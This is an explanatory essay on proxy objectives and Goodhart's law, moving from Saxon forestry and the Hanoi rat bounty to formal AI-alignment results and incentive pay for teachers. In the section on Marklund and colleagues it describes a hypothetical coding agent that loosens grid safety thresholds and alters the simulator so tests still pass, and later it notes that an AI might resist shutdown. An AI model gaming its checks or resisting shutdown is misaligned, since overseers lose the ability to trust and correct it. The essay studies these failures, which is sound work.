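# Proxy objectives and the background conditions they leave out

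## Proxies, background conditions and three sources of goals

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants, such as test scores for pupils' education. Governments, firms and engineers set such objectives because they can measure them. A proxy leaves out many other things they care about, which are in good order when they choose it. A person or machine that pursues the proxy hard enough to disturb those things can cause problems. Economists, ecologists and AI researchers have all described versions of this problem, often under the name of Goodhart's law. One of the best-known examples comes from German forestry and predates these fields' interest in the problem.

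### Timber in Prussia and Saxony

The political scientist James C. Scott tells the story in the first chapter of *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020). Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony faced a growing shortage of wood and set out to manage the state's forests scientifically. They were interested in almost nothing about a forest except one number, the revenue its timber would yield each year. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into roughly equal plots and cut one a year, which worked poorly for planning because the amount of good timber varied from plot to plot.

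The new foresters counted trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and the number of nails missing from each box showed how many trees of that size were on the plot. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and drew up tables that foresters could use to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The aim was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood."

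Foresters then planted forests to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and sells well, became the standard crop. The first planting made so much money that hardly anyone tried to go back to mixed forest.

Peasants immediately lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old forest had given them. The loss in timber production took about a century to show, since a single crop could need eighty years to mature. According to Scott, the first spruces grew well largely because of the soil that the old forest had built up, and clearing litter and dead wood stopped that soil from renewing itself. The second planting grew worse. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

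In this example the proxy objective is the volume of saleable timber. The true objective is everything the person setting the goal cares about, including what no one could write down. A Saxon official presumably wanted timber for his successors too, and he certainly wanted peasants to have enough firewood that they didn't poach. A background condition is something that matters and that held when someone chose the proxy, but that the proxy leaves out. Fertile soil and the villagers' fodder were both background conditions.

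The fourth term, optimisation pressure, is how thoroughly a system searches for ways to raise its objective. It helps explain what changed after 1765. The crown had long valued its forests for timber revenue, so the proxy was nearly the same, but foresters could now go further in pursuit of it. Felling one plot a year also did damage, as the wood shortage showed, but it raised the yield far less than replacing the forest with whichever tree scored best in the tables.

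### Did the yields fall?

Forest-growth research offers little support for the figure of 20 to 30 percent. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, a paper for the 1997 World Forestry Congress, Evans looked for places where a second or third planting had demonstrably grown worse than the one before, and found few. Reports from the 1920s described ailing spruce in Saxony, but Evans attributes much of the trouble to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He also measured three successive crops of pine in Swaziland, grown as intensively as anywhere, and found no decline on 86 percent of the forest.

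FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a subsequent review evidently by the same researcher, adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. It also warns that records are thin because foresters rarely keep measurements from one rotation to the next. Those who compared rotations mostly did so because they already suspected a decline, so the older literature may over-represent bad sites.

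The best independent check is *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014). It uses experimental plots that foresters have surveyed since the 1870s, including 36 plots of pure, even-aged spruce, some with successive stands on the same ground. For a spruce stand of a given age, volume growth rose by 10 percent between 1960 and 2000. *Changes in emission regime for nitrogen and sulfur in Germany* describes the Höglwald, a stand in Bavaria that is the second generation of spruce on former hardwood land. The stand is in the top class of the yield tables, although by Scott's account a stand of this kind should be failing.

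None of this proves that the soil was unharmed. Pretzsch and colleagues attribute the faster growth mainly to warmer, longer growing seasons together with nitrogen from the air. Average nitrogen deposition in Central Europe rose from about 2.5 to more than 9 kilograms per hectare a year over the twentieth century. That much added nitrogen could hide a modest loss of fertility, but it is harder to see how it could hide a general and lasting fall of a quarter.

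More importantly, the investigators excluded plots that storms or bark beetles had hit, and Scott lists storms and pests among the main problems with planting one species at one age. The remaining plots can show how fast undisturbed spruce grows, but not how often storms or beetles damage it. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that German spruce stocks fell by 17 percent between the 2012 and 2022 inventories, while pine stocks grew, and attributes the decline to climate change. The inventory totals don't show whether mixed stands would have fared better in the same weather.

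South Australia is a better-documented case of neglected soil than Saxony. The second crop of Monterey pine there grew about 30 percent less than the first. Researchers traced the drop to harvesting and site preparation that destroyed organic matter, and to weeds that moved in afterwards. Foresters changed those practices and planted better stock, and according to FAO the later crops now grow substantially better than the first one did. The later crops are still single-species plantations, which counts against Scott's diagnosis that the lack of diversity is the root of the trouble. The missing condition was organic matter, and foresters could restore it without giving up the monoculture.

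Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, raises a separate objection, that Scott and others have told the history mainly through foresters who wanted uniformity. German foresters were already warning of disease and impoverished soil in the 1880s. The Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman, who also wanted maximum yields, argued in the 1910s and 1920s that foresters should choose methods by whether they maintain the soil's capacity to produce. People in a field may therefore know about a background condition even though the number they are trying to maximize leaves it out.

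The villagers' losses are the part of Scott's example that holds up best, though they get the least attention. The villagers lost their fodder and medicines whatever happened to the spruce. Exhausted soil would eventually have lowered the timber yield, but the loss of fodder would not have affected it, so a forester who watched only the yield might never have learned of that loss.

### Omissions and bad correlates

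The officials did want timber, and they measured it accurately. Their fault was omission, and improving the measure would not have saved anything it left out. A bad correlate is a different fault, in which someone measures something nobody wants for its own sake, because it usually goes along with what they do want.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a bounty on rats in Hanoi. In 1902 the French colonial government, afraid of plague, paid residents for dead rats, and later paid one cent for each tail as a proxy for a dead rat. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents began farming rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

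The two faults need different repairs. The government in Hanoi needed a better measure of how many rats were alive. The Saxon foresters already had a good measure and needed something in addition to it, such as a rule about litter or a right of grazing. Describing timber yield as a bad correlate of the whole true objective is formally correct, but it leads people to keep improving the measurement of timber. Many real cases have both faults.

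John and colleagues propose a single mechanism for all such cases, which they call proxy failure. Whenever feedback such as payment, reinforcement or selection promotes an imperfect proxy, it creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, and the two diverge unless something in the system prevents this. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to cheat, and it applies to peacocks' tails and machine-learning systems as well as to rat catchers.

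Fernández-Dols (2024), replying to that article in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, doubts that proxies can succeed or fail at all. He argues that goals such as good education or justice have too many meanings for any single concrete measure to translate, so what people call a proxy's success is a social system's willingness to keep up an illusion. This objection has force when the goal is that abstract, but less against the Hanoi bounty, where the goal of having fewer rats was concrete. It also has less force against omissions generally, because we can see that a village has lost its firewood without being able to state everything the village wants from a forest.

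### Why instructions leave things out

An ordinary instruction assumes that other things stay equal. Someone who asks for more timber does not add that the soil should stay fertile and the streams should keep running. People reasonably leave out such conditions because most of what they care about is acceptable at any given time, and a useful instruction identifies the one thing that is not. Economists who study contracts treat this incompleteness as normal in any agreement.

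John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into a similar problem when he tried to write down common sense in logic. He called it the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper, he discussed the old puzzle of missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river by rowing boat. The boat will carry them only if it has oars, if the oars are unbroken, if the boat does not leak, and so on; however long the list, anyone can think of another condition. McCarthy proposed a form of default reasoning, in which a machine assumes the boat is usable unless it has some reason to think otherwise. This works fairly well for boats, because crossing a river does not normally destroy the oars. Defaults about what people value are less reliable. A system that searches widely for ways to raise one quantity may disrupt conditions that everyone took for granted, and the harder it searches, the weaker their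 past stability is as evidence that they will continue to hold. AI researchers have since proved a theorem about a version of this problem, concerning the attributes an objective leaves out.

### Goodhart's law

The most famous statement about proxies began as a remark on British monetary policy. Economists had estimated a seemingly stable relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money the public held, and the Bank of England hoped to use it to control money growth by changing interest rates. After a reform of bank lending in 1971, the money supply grew much faster than that relation predicted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

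The version most people know, that when a measure becomes a target "it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. It is broader than what Goodhart claimed, and vaguer about how the damage comes about. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, writing in 2018 with AI in mind, separated four mechanisms:

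- Regressional: whoever picks the highest scores also picks the largest errors in the score, so the winners disappoint.
- Extremal: a relation that held over the ordinary range of the proxy breaks down at values nobody had seen before.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal went together without the proxy causing the goal, so pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn what the proxy rewards and supply it, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did.

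The forests come closest to the extremal kind. At the modest yields of an old mixed wood, a forest could produce more timber and stay healthy, and nobody had tried the higher yields of pure spruce. But the forests fit this kind only loosely, because all four mechanisms describe how a measure stops tracking what it stood for, and the foresters' count of timber stayed accurate.

### Where a goal comes from

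Nobody can list every background condition in advance, so it matters whether the missing ones can be added to a goal later. It helps to sort the cases by where the goal's content comes from and what can correct it.

A goal fixed in advance is an objective that someone writes down before the system acts and that does not change in response to what the system encounters. The order to deliver the greatest constant volume of wood is an example. Such a goal has to be corrected from outside the system. Even if a forester sees that a stand is failing and understands why, the order remains in force until someone with the authority to rewrite it does so.

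A goal learned from data takes its content from human choices, ratings, behaviour or records. Suppose the Saxon officials had spent ten years recording what villagers carried out of the woods, then inferred from those records what the forest was for. Their list would have included fodder, bark and kindling, even if no one had thought to mention them, but it would have omitted soil fungi, because villagers didn't take them home. More data can correct a learned goal only if the missing condition has left some trace in that data.

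A goal or limit derived from constraints depends on what must be true in the world for something to persist. Examples include the rule that foresters should never cut faster than the forest regrows, and a fishing quota set by the growth rate of the stock. Measurement can show that such a limit is wrong. If the stock keeps shrinking, the quota was wrong, whatever anyone believes or prefers. But measurement can't determine which thing ought to persist. In the forestry example, someone chose to sustain the supply of wood, and a rule designed for that protects grazing only by luck.

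This is a convenient way to sort cases rather than an established taxonomy, and real systems mix the kinds. The Saxon order was a mixture, since "greatest possible" is a fixed demand and "constant" is a limit that depends on how trees grow. A goal can also fall into different categories depending on which of the two questions is asked. Developers of a chatbot may infer a goal from thousands of users' ratings and then freeze it while they train the system to score well. The goal's content comes from data, but during training it is no easier to correct than the Saxon order was.

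## A formal model of what happens to the attributes an objective leaves out

A timber order that never mentions soil may do little harm while foresters pursue it mildly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when pursuing such an objective harder must do damage.

The model has a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine that changes the world on the person's behalf. The person's utility represents the true objective, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The remaining, unmentioned attributes represent the background conditions.

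The model represents limited resources by giving every state of the world a cost, which rises with each attribute. The machine can only reach states whose cost stays within a fixed limit. Once it reaches that limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst value it can take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as the limit allows, whatever route it takes.

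Their Theorem 1 is that if the machine settles in some final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. If one of them were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The machine could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so it would not have settled in that state.

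This argument holds even without measurement error, so it applies to foresters who count their timber perfectly. But it doesn't yet show that the person ends up worse off, because the person also gains whatever the proxy measures.

### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on A + B as the proxy.

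The paper gives no starting values and says only that diversity and well-being begin high, as they might under a chronological ranking. Suppose the system starts at (4, 4, 5, 5) and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | A, B, C, D | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Resources fully used | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 6.68, 6.68, 2.32, 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
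| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to 82, so the system can raise A and B without changing C or D. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it has used all the resources and reached the best available state. After that, it can raise A and B only by lowering C and D. This is overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. Researchers who train chatbots on human ratings have measured curves of the same shape.

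The trade gets worse as it goes on. Raising A and B from 7 to 7.07 adds only 0.14 to the proxy but uses up the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using what they call sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. In this example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue is therefore a better use of resources than diversity at first (0.125 against 0.1), but a much worse one by the third row of the table (0.07 against 0.22).

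### How far utility can fall

In the example, utility ends about four points below where it started, but Theorem 2 covers losses of any size. For any level of utility u, it gives a condition under which the machine eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that an attribute it omits has a low enough lower bound.

The condition is that, for every u, the set of states within the cost limit that have a utility of at least u is compact. Here, compact means that the set contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has a utility below u. States in the set may violate the lower bounds.

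The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and has a utility of at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one gives a higher score than any acceptable state has, so a machine that keeps raising its score must eventually leave the acceptable states. The lower bound matters because the machine needs room to lower the attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set of acceptable states is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that a machine can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or above.

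In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a two-attribute example to show why the lower bound on an omitted attribute matters. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, but the machine maximizes only x, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the machine ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty can fall to −10, the machine gives up ten units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, which leaves happiness at 4.32 and utility at about −5.7.

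This kind of loss cannot occur in the recommender example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the theorem's conditions. Resource use rises with the square of diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. The system would therefore stop at zero, however low the bound was.

Compactness fails when trading one attribute for another keeps raising utility, however far the trade goes. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the machine gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule out such cases. Roughly, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Many real goods seem to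 have diminishing returns. For example, a tenth hour of videos in a day is worth less to a viewer than the first.

### Neth's conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail. One of his objections is that compactness does not guarantee harm. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, and beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness holds, yet the machine ends up raising utility to 4.25. Theorem 2 predicts harm only if the bounds are low enough, which they might not be.

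He also objects that compactness excludes too much. Suppose utility has a lower limit, and set u at that limit. Every affordable state then has a utility of at least u, and these states extend downwards without end, so the set of them isn't compact. But an S-shaped function could squeeze the utility x + y into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping all states in the same order. The machine would make the same trades and arrive at the same lopsided state. It would be strange to count this as a failure on one numerical scale and not on the other.

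Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its bound is worse than the start.

By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its bound, so Minimal Balance implies that a machine that maximises the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and implies that the machine ends up in a worse state than the one it started in.

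The recommender satisfies both. Its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), where diversity is well above zero. If diversity is at zero, the system does best by dividing the resources equally among revenue, engagement quality and well-being, which gives each a value of about 5.77 and a total utility of 17.3. The starting utility was 18, so even a proxy that left out only diversity would end below the start.

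Whether a proxy does harm depends on how good the starting state was. From (4, 4, 4, 4), with a utility of 16, that three-attribute proxy would be an improvement. The designers' original proxy would still reduce utility, to 14.1, even though Actual Balance no longer holds. So although Actual Balance guarantees harm, harm can also occur without it.

Actual Balance in effect assumes that important background conditions hold at the start. This is plausible for the Saxon forests, but less so where the attributes the objective omits are already near their worst and so can't get much worse.

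Neth's version also covers some bad correlates, because the proof of Theorem 1 never uses the assumption that people value what the proxy measures. In Hanoi, if rat control and the supply of tails competed for residents' time, residents who maximised tails would reduce rat control to its minimum.

All these results describe where the machine ends up, so neither version predicts how soon the harm occurs. A machine that stops early may have done only good. Neth also notes that the machine's actions are the only events in the model, so it leaves out natural disasters and people who game the proxy.

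### Passing a strict test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing an objective against human judgement before a system acts on it can guarantee very little. In their simplest setting, the world has a finite number of states, and humans and the AI agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states on which the two may disagree. Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if, under every method of optimisation, increasing optimisation pressure drives the human value towards that of the worst state.

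In the example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, and two trains are approaching. The humans want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

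The agent agrees exactly with the humans about three of the four states. If the test tolerates disagreement on one of the four, the agent passes and then crashes the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that this generalises. If the humans consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, some catastrophic agent can pass any test that tolerates even one disagreement. With twenty switches, the developers would need to be right about all of the roughly one million settings. This requirement loosens slightly if the humans regard some states as perfect. An agent that also gave one of those states the top value might end up there instead of in the disaster, so a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about every perfect state and the disaster.

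In a continuous world, an agent can pass any test of this kind and still most prefer the state that is worst by human values. Suppose the test draws states at random and allows a small probability that the agent's value differs from the human value by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues start from the human values and add a spike at the worst state, which makes it the agent's favourite. However strict the test is, they can make the spike narrow enough for the agent to pass.

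These proofs show that a catastrophic agent could pass, but not that one is likely to. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spiked function is not particularly natural and that training may favour simpler functions. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces, which they do not have. The proofs also depend on how developers choose test cases. An examiner who deliberately asked about the crash would have caught the railway agent. Developers can't do this for disasters that nobody has thought of, which are the hardest cases.

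### How much a designer would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

One of their examples is an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so the code still passes. The reward doesn't measure the protection the shutdowns provide, and the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

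Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy would probably fall over and lie there. The second is the best result from a highly capable system that maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They have in mind situations where the second is far worse than the first. A catastrophe is any performance below a chosen safety threshold between the two.

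They prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain about the designer's wishes:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable system trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the system might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D is a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, here the safety threshold and a figure slightly above the worse baseline. In typical cases D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may be impossible, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

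The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower figure of 0.01 and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that safe outcomes are far rarer than this. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these figures as illustrations and did not measure them.

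The proof also assumes that the designer's feelings about one outcome reveal nothing about their feelings about any other, which is rarely true of human preferences. Their second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes so that everything within a group is equally good. They argue that the bound would still be very large, but this assumes that a whole group is no easier to attain than a single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could probably keep the lights on in almost any environment, but could rarely produce one exact sequence of log files.

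Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns a system that starts from the best uninformed policies, with a setting for optimisation pressure that limits how far it can move away from them. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of pressure do better on average than those policies. The theorem requires that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, so that even a little information can improve the choice among them. It doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or the right pressure.

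### Listing more attributes

The obvious way to fix an omission is to list more objectives. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a systematic way to do this for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists every objective of a task and repeatedly asks why each one matters. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, and driving smoothly matters because it spares passengers discomfort. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip length in seconds for saving time.

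This usually produces more variables than anyone wants to measure. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which variables cause which, and treat a variable as covered if the designer measures it or has covered all its causes. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers every variable. To set the weights, the designer chooses between pairs of invented trips, for example a faster one and a cheaper one. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and an algorithm picks pairs that narrow them down quickly.

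The procedure should catch objectives that a designer would remember if asked, but Shi and Knox report no experiments, and they assume that every fundamental objective has measurable stand-ins. The later steps cannot restore an attribute that the designer never thought of. Their example table for driving has no entry for traffic on the residential streets that a car might use as a shortcut.

The step that removes variables can also create new omissions. The designer can safely leave out a variable if they have covered all of its causes. But if the system finds a way to affect the variable that the graph doesn't include, the variable becomes an unmentioned attribute.

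An objective that includes every attribute humans value can still fail if its weights are wrong. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives enough weight to the number of meals, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues consider agents that value every attribute humans value but trade them off differently. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some agent of this kind drives human value down to a given level exactly when a state at that level lies on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling.

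Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality twice their proper weight. Utility ends at 19.0, still above the starting 18. With ten times the proper weight, it ends at 15.5. Shi and Knox's questions about pairs of trips could probably correct a tenfold error quickly.

### Holding attributes constant and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, if the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. Starting at (4, 4, 5, 5), the recommender would raise A and B to 5 and stop at the best possible state, partly by luck, because diversity and well-being were already at their ideal values. Starting at (4, 4, 2, 2), it would raise utility from 12 to 17.6 but could never reach 20, because it must leave diversity and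 well-being at 2.

The machine has to protect attributes that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to make it do so by penalising changes to the world in general, but this penalty may also block changes that people want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person looks at the current state and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, any increase in it raises true utility as long as the world stays close to its current state. The machine must therefore change the world only slightly between checks.

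Another assumption is that the machine does not waste resources. Otherwise, it might destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two ideas gives the best result. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others constant. Suppose the recommender has already gone too far, to (6.68, 6.68, 2.32, 2.32). A round with revenue and diversity as the proxy brings both to 5. A second round with engagement quality and well-being brings those to 5 as well, which returns utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state if utility and cost have suitable shapes.

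Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute and know its sensitivity, and that someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious objection to the guarantee, but a weaker one to the practice of changing the proxy. A company might be able to survey its users' well-being twice a year even if it can't measure well-being every time it ranks a post. Neth accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

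Marklund and colleagues also favour continual updating. Their bound applies only to an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. If the system can ask about outcomes as they become relevant, the designer no longer needs to describe every contingency in advance. They leave open when asking would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Stopping early

A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is for the person to stop the machine when true utility starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. The person only needs to know whether true utility is rising or falling, and doesn't have to measure every attribute. This may never reach the best state, but it avoids a long decline.

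It can be hard to tell even whether utility is rising or falling. Some of the damage may be delayed, as with soil that takes decades to lose its fertility. Utility may also fall for unrelated reasons, in which case stopping could make matters worse. A capable AI system might also resist being switched off.

Setting a stopping point in advance is even harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate a proxy's breaking point before they reach it, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

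The recommender example supports the first part of this argument. Utility peaks when the proxy reaches 10. If diversity and well-being mattered only half as much, the proxy could follow the same path, but utility would peak when the proxy reached 12.6. Someone who saw only revenue and engagement quality could not tell which case they were in. This also makes it hard to choose the limit that Maier and colleagues call for, because a limit might come too late, or so early that the system achieves little.

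Developers already restrain their systems in similar ways. Marklund and colleagues describe how developers may train a language model for only a limited time, or penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Goldilocks' Law gives some theoretical support for this restraint, but developers still have to find the right amount by trial and error.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another form of restraint, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q, such as the best 1 percent, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the quantilizer chose at random from all possible actions. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind but prove nothing about them.

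Quantilizers work well against the rare, isolated errors in Cross and colleagues' proofs. Suppose that one of the million settings of twenty switches causes a crash, and that the agent wrongly ranks it first. An agent that maximises its values will always choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent will choose it about once in 10,000 times. But with only two switches there are four settings, and a quantilizer that picks from the top half would still crash the trains half the time.

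They offer less protection against omitted attributes. In the recommender, every state with a proxy score of 13.5 or more, not just a few freak ones, leaves so little for diversity and well-being that true utility is at most 17.7, below the starting 18. If q is so small that the system only picks from these states, it always does harm. A larger q adds milder states, but also many that score poorly on everything. Choosing q well again requires some knowledge of what the proxy leaves out.

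## Teachers judged by test scores

Quantilizers and early stopping limit how hard a machine pursues a proxy. An employer can limit how hard workers pursue one by paying them little or nothing for their results on it. In the early 1990s, economists worked out when this is the best policy. One of their main examples was a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

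When a school authority pays teachers bonuses for test scores, it sets the goal in a formula written before the year begins. Supporters expected such bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed salary.

### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. The usual explanation was that workers dislike risk. A teacher whose pay depends on scores earns less in a year with a weak class, and will want higher average pay in return. Holmstrom and Milgrom found another reason, which applies even to workers who don't mind risk.

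In their model, a worker divides time among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. How tiring the work is depends only on the total time, not on how it is divided among the tasks. The worker does a certain amount of work willingly and needs extra pay only to do more.

Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week, some on material the tests cover and the rest on everything else. The value of the teaching is the square root of the product of tested and untested hours. On a fixed salary, the teacher doesn't mind how the time is divided and so follows the school's wishes. An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20, the most that 40 hours can produce.

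Now the school adds a bonus for tested hours. Moving an hour from untested to tested work earns the teacher money and takes no extra effort, so the teacher moves every hour. Even if the teacher also works longer, perhaps 50 hours, the value is √(50 × 0) = 0. A bonus of one dollar an hour has the same effect on the split as a bonus of a hundred dollars. A penalty for tested hours would be no better, because the teacher would then abandon the tested material. The best bonus is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail.

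In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted attributes reach their lower bounds only after the machine has pushed the proxy to its limit. For the teacher, even the smallest bonus for test scores is enough to push untested work to its minimum, because the teacher loses nothing by moving hours to tested material.

### What the result depends on

The example's result is stark because its assumptions are extreme. Value is the square root of a product, so it falls to zero if either kind of teaching gets no hours. If value were the sum of the hours, 50 tested hours would be worth 50, and the bonus would be an improvement. If the school could observe untested hours, it could pay for both kinds at the same rate. If teachers found a week of only drilling more tiring than a varied one, a modest bonus would shift only part of their time.

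Suppose each extra hour of tested work displaces only half an hour of untested work, and the teacher works half an hour longer to make up the rest.

| Tested hours | Untested hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 15.8 |

A small bonus now helps and a large one does harm. Overoptimisation begins at 30 tested hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula that covers cases like this. If the scores measure tested work without error, it reduces to:

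best bonus = V₁ − s × V₂

V₁ is the value of one more tested hour, V₂ is the value of one more untested hour, and s is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. If s is zero, the school should pay a bonus of V₁ for each extra tested hour. If s is 1 and the two kinds of hour are equally valuable, it should pay no bonus. s can also be negative, because pupils who read well may be easier to teach about everything else, and the bonus should then be larger than V₁. Random error in the scores lowers the best bonus because it exposes the teacher to risk.

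Under the formula, even a perfectly accurate reading test can justify a bonus of zero if reading lessons displace something no one can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion while contracts for home improvements rarely do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so the builder cannot save time by doing poor work. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline.

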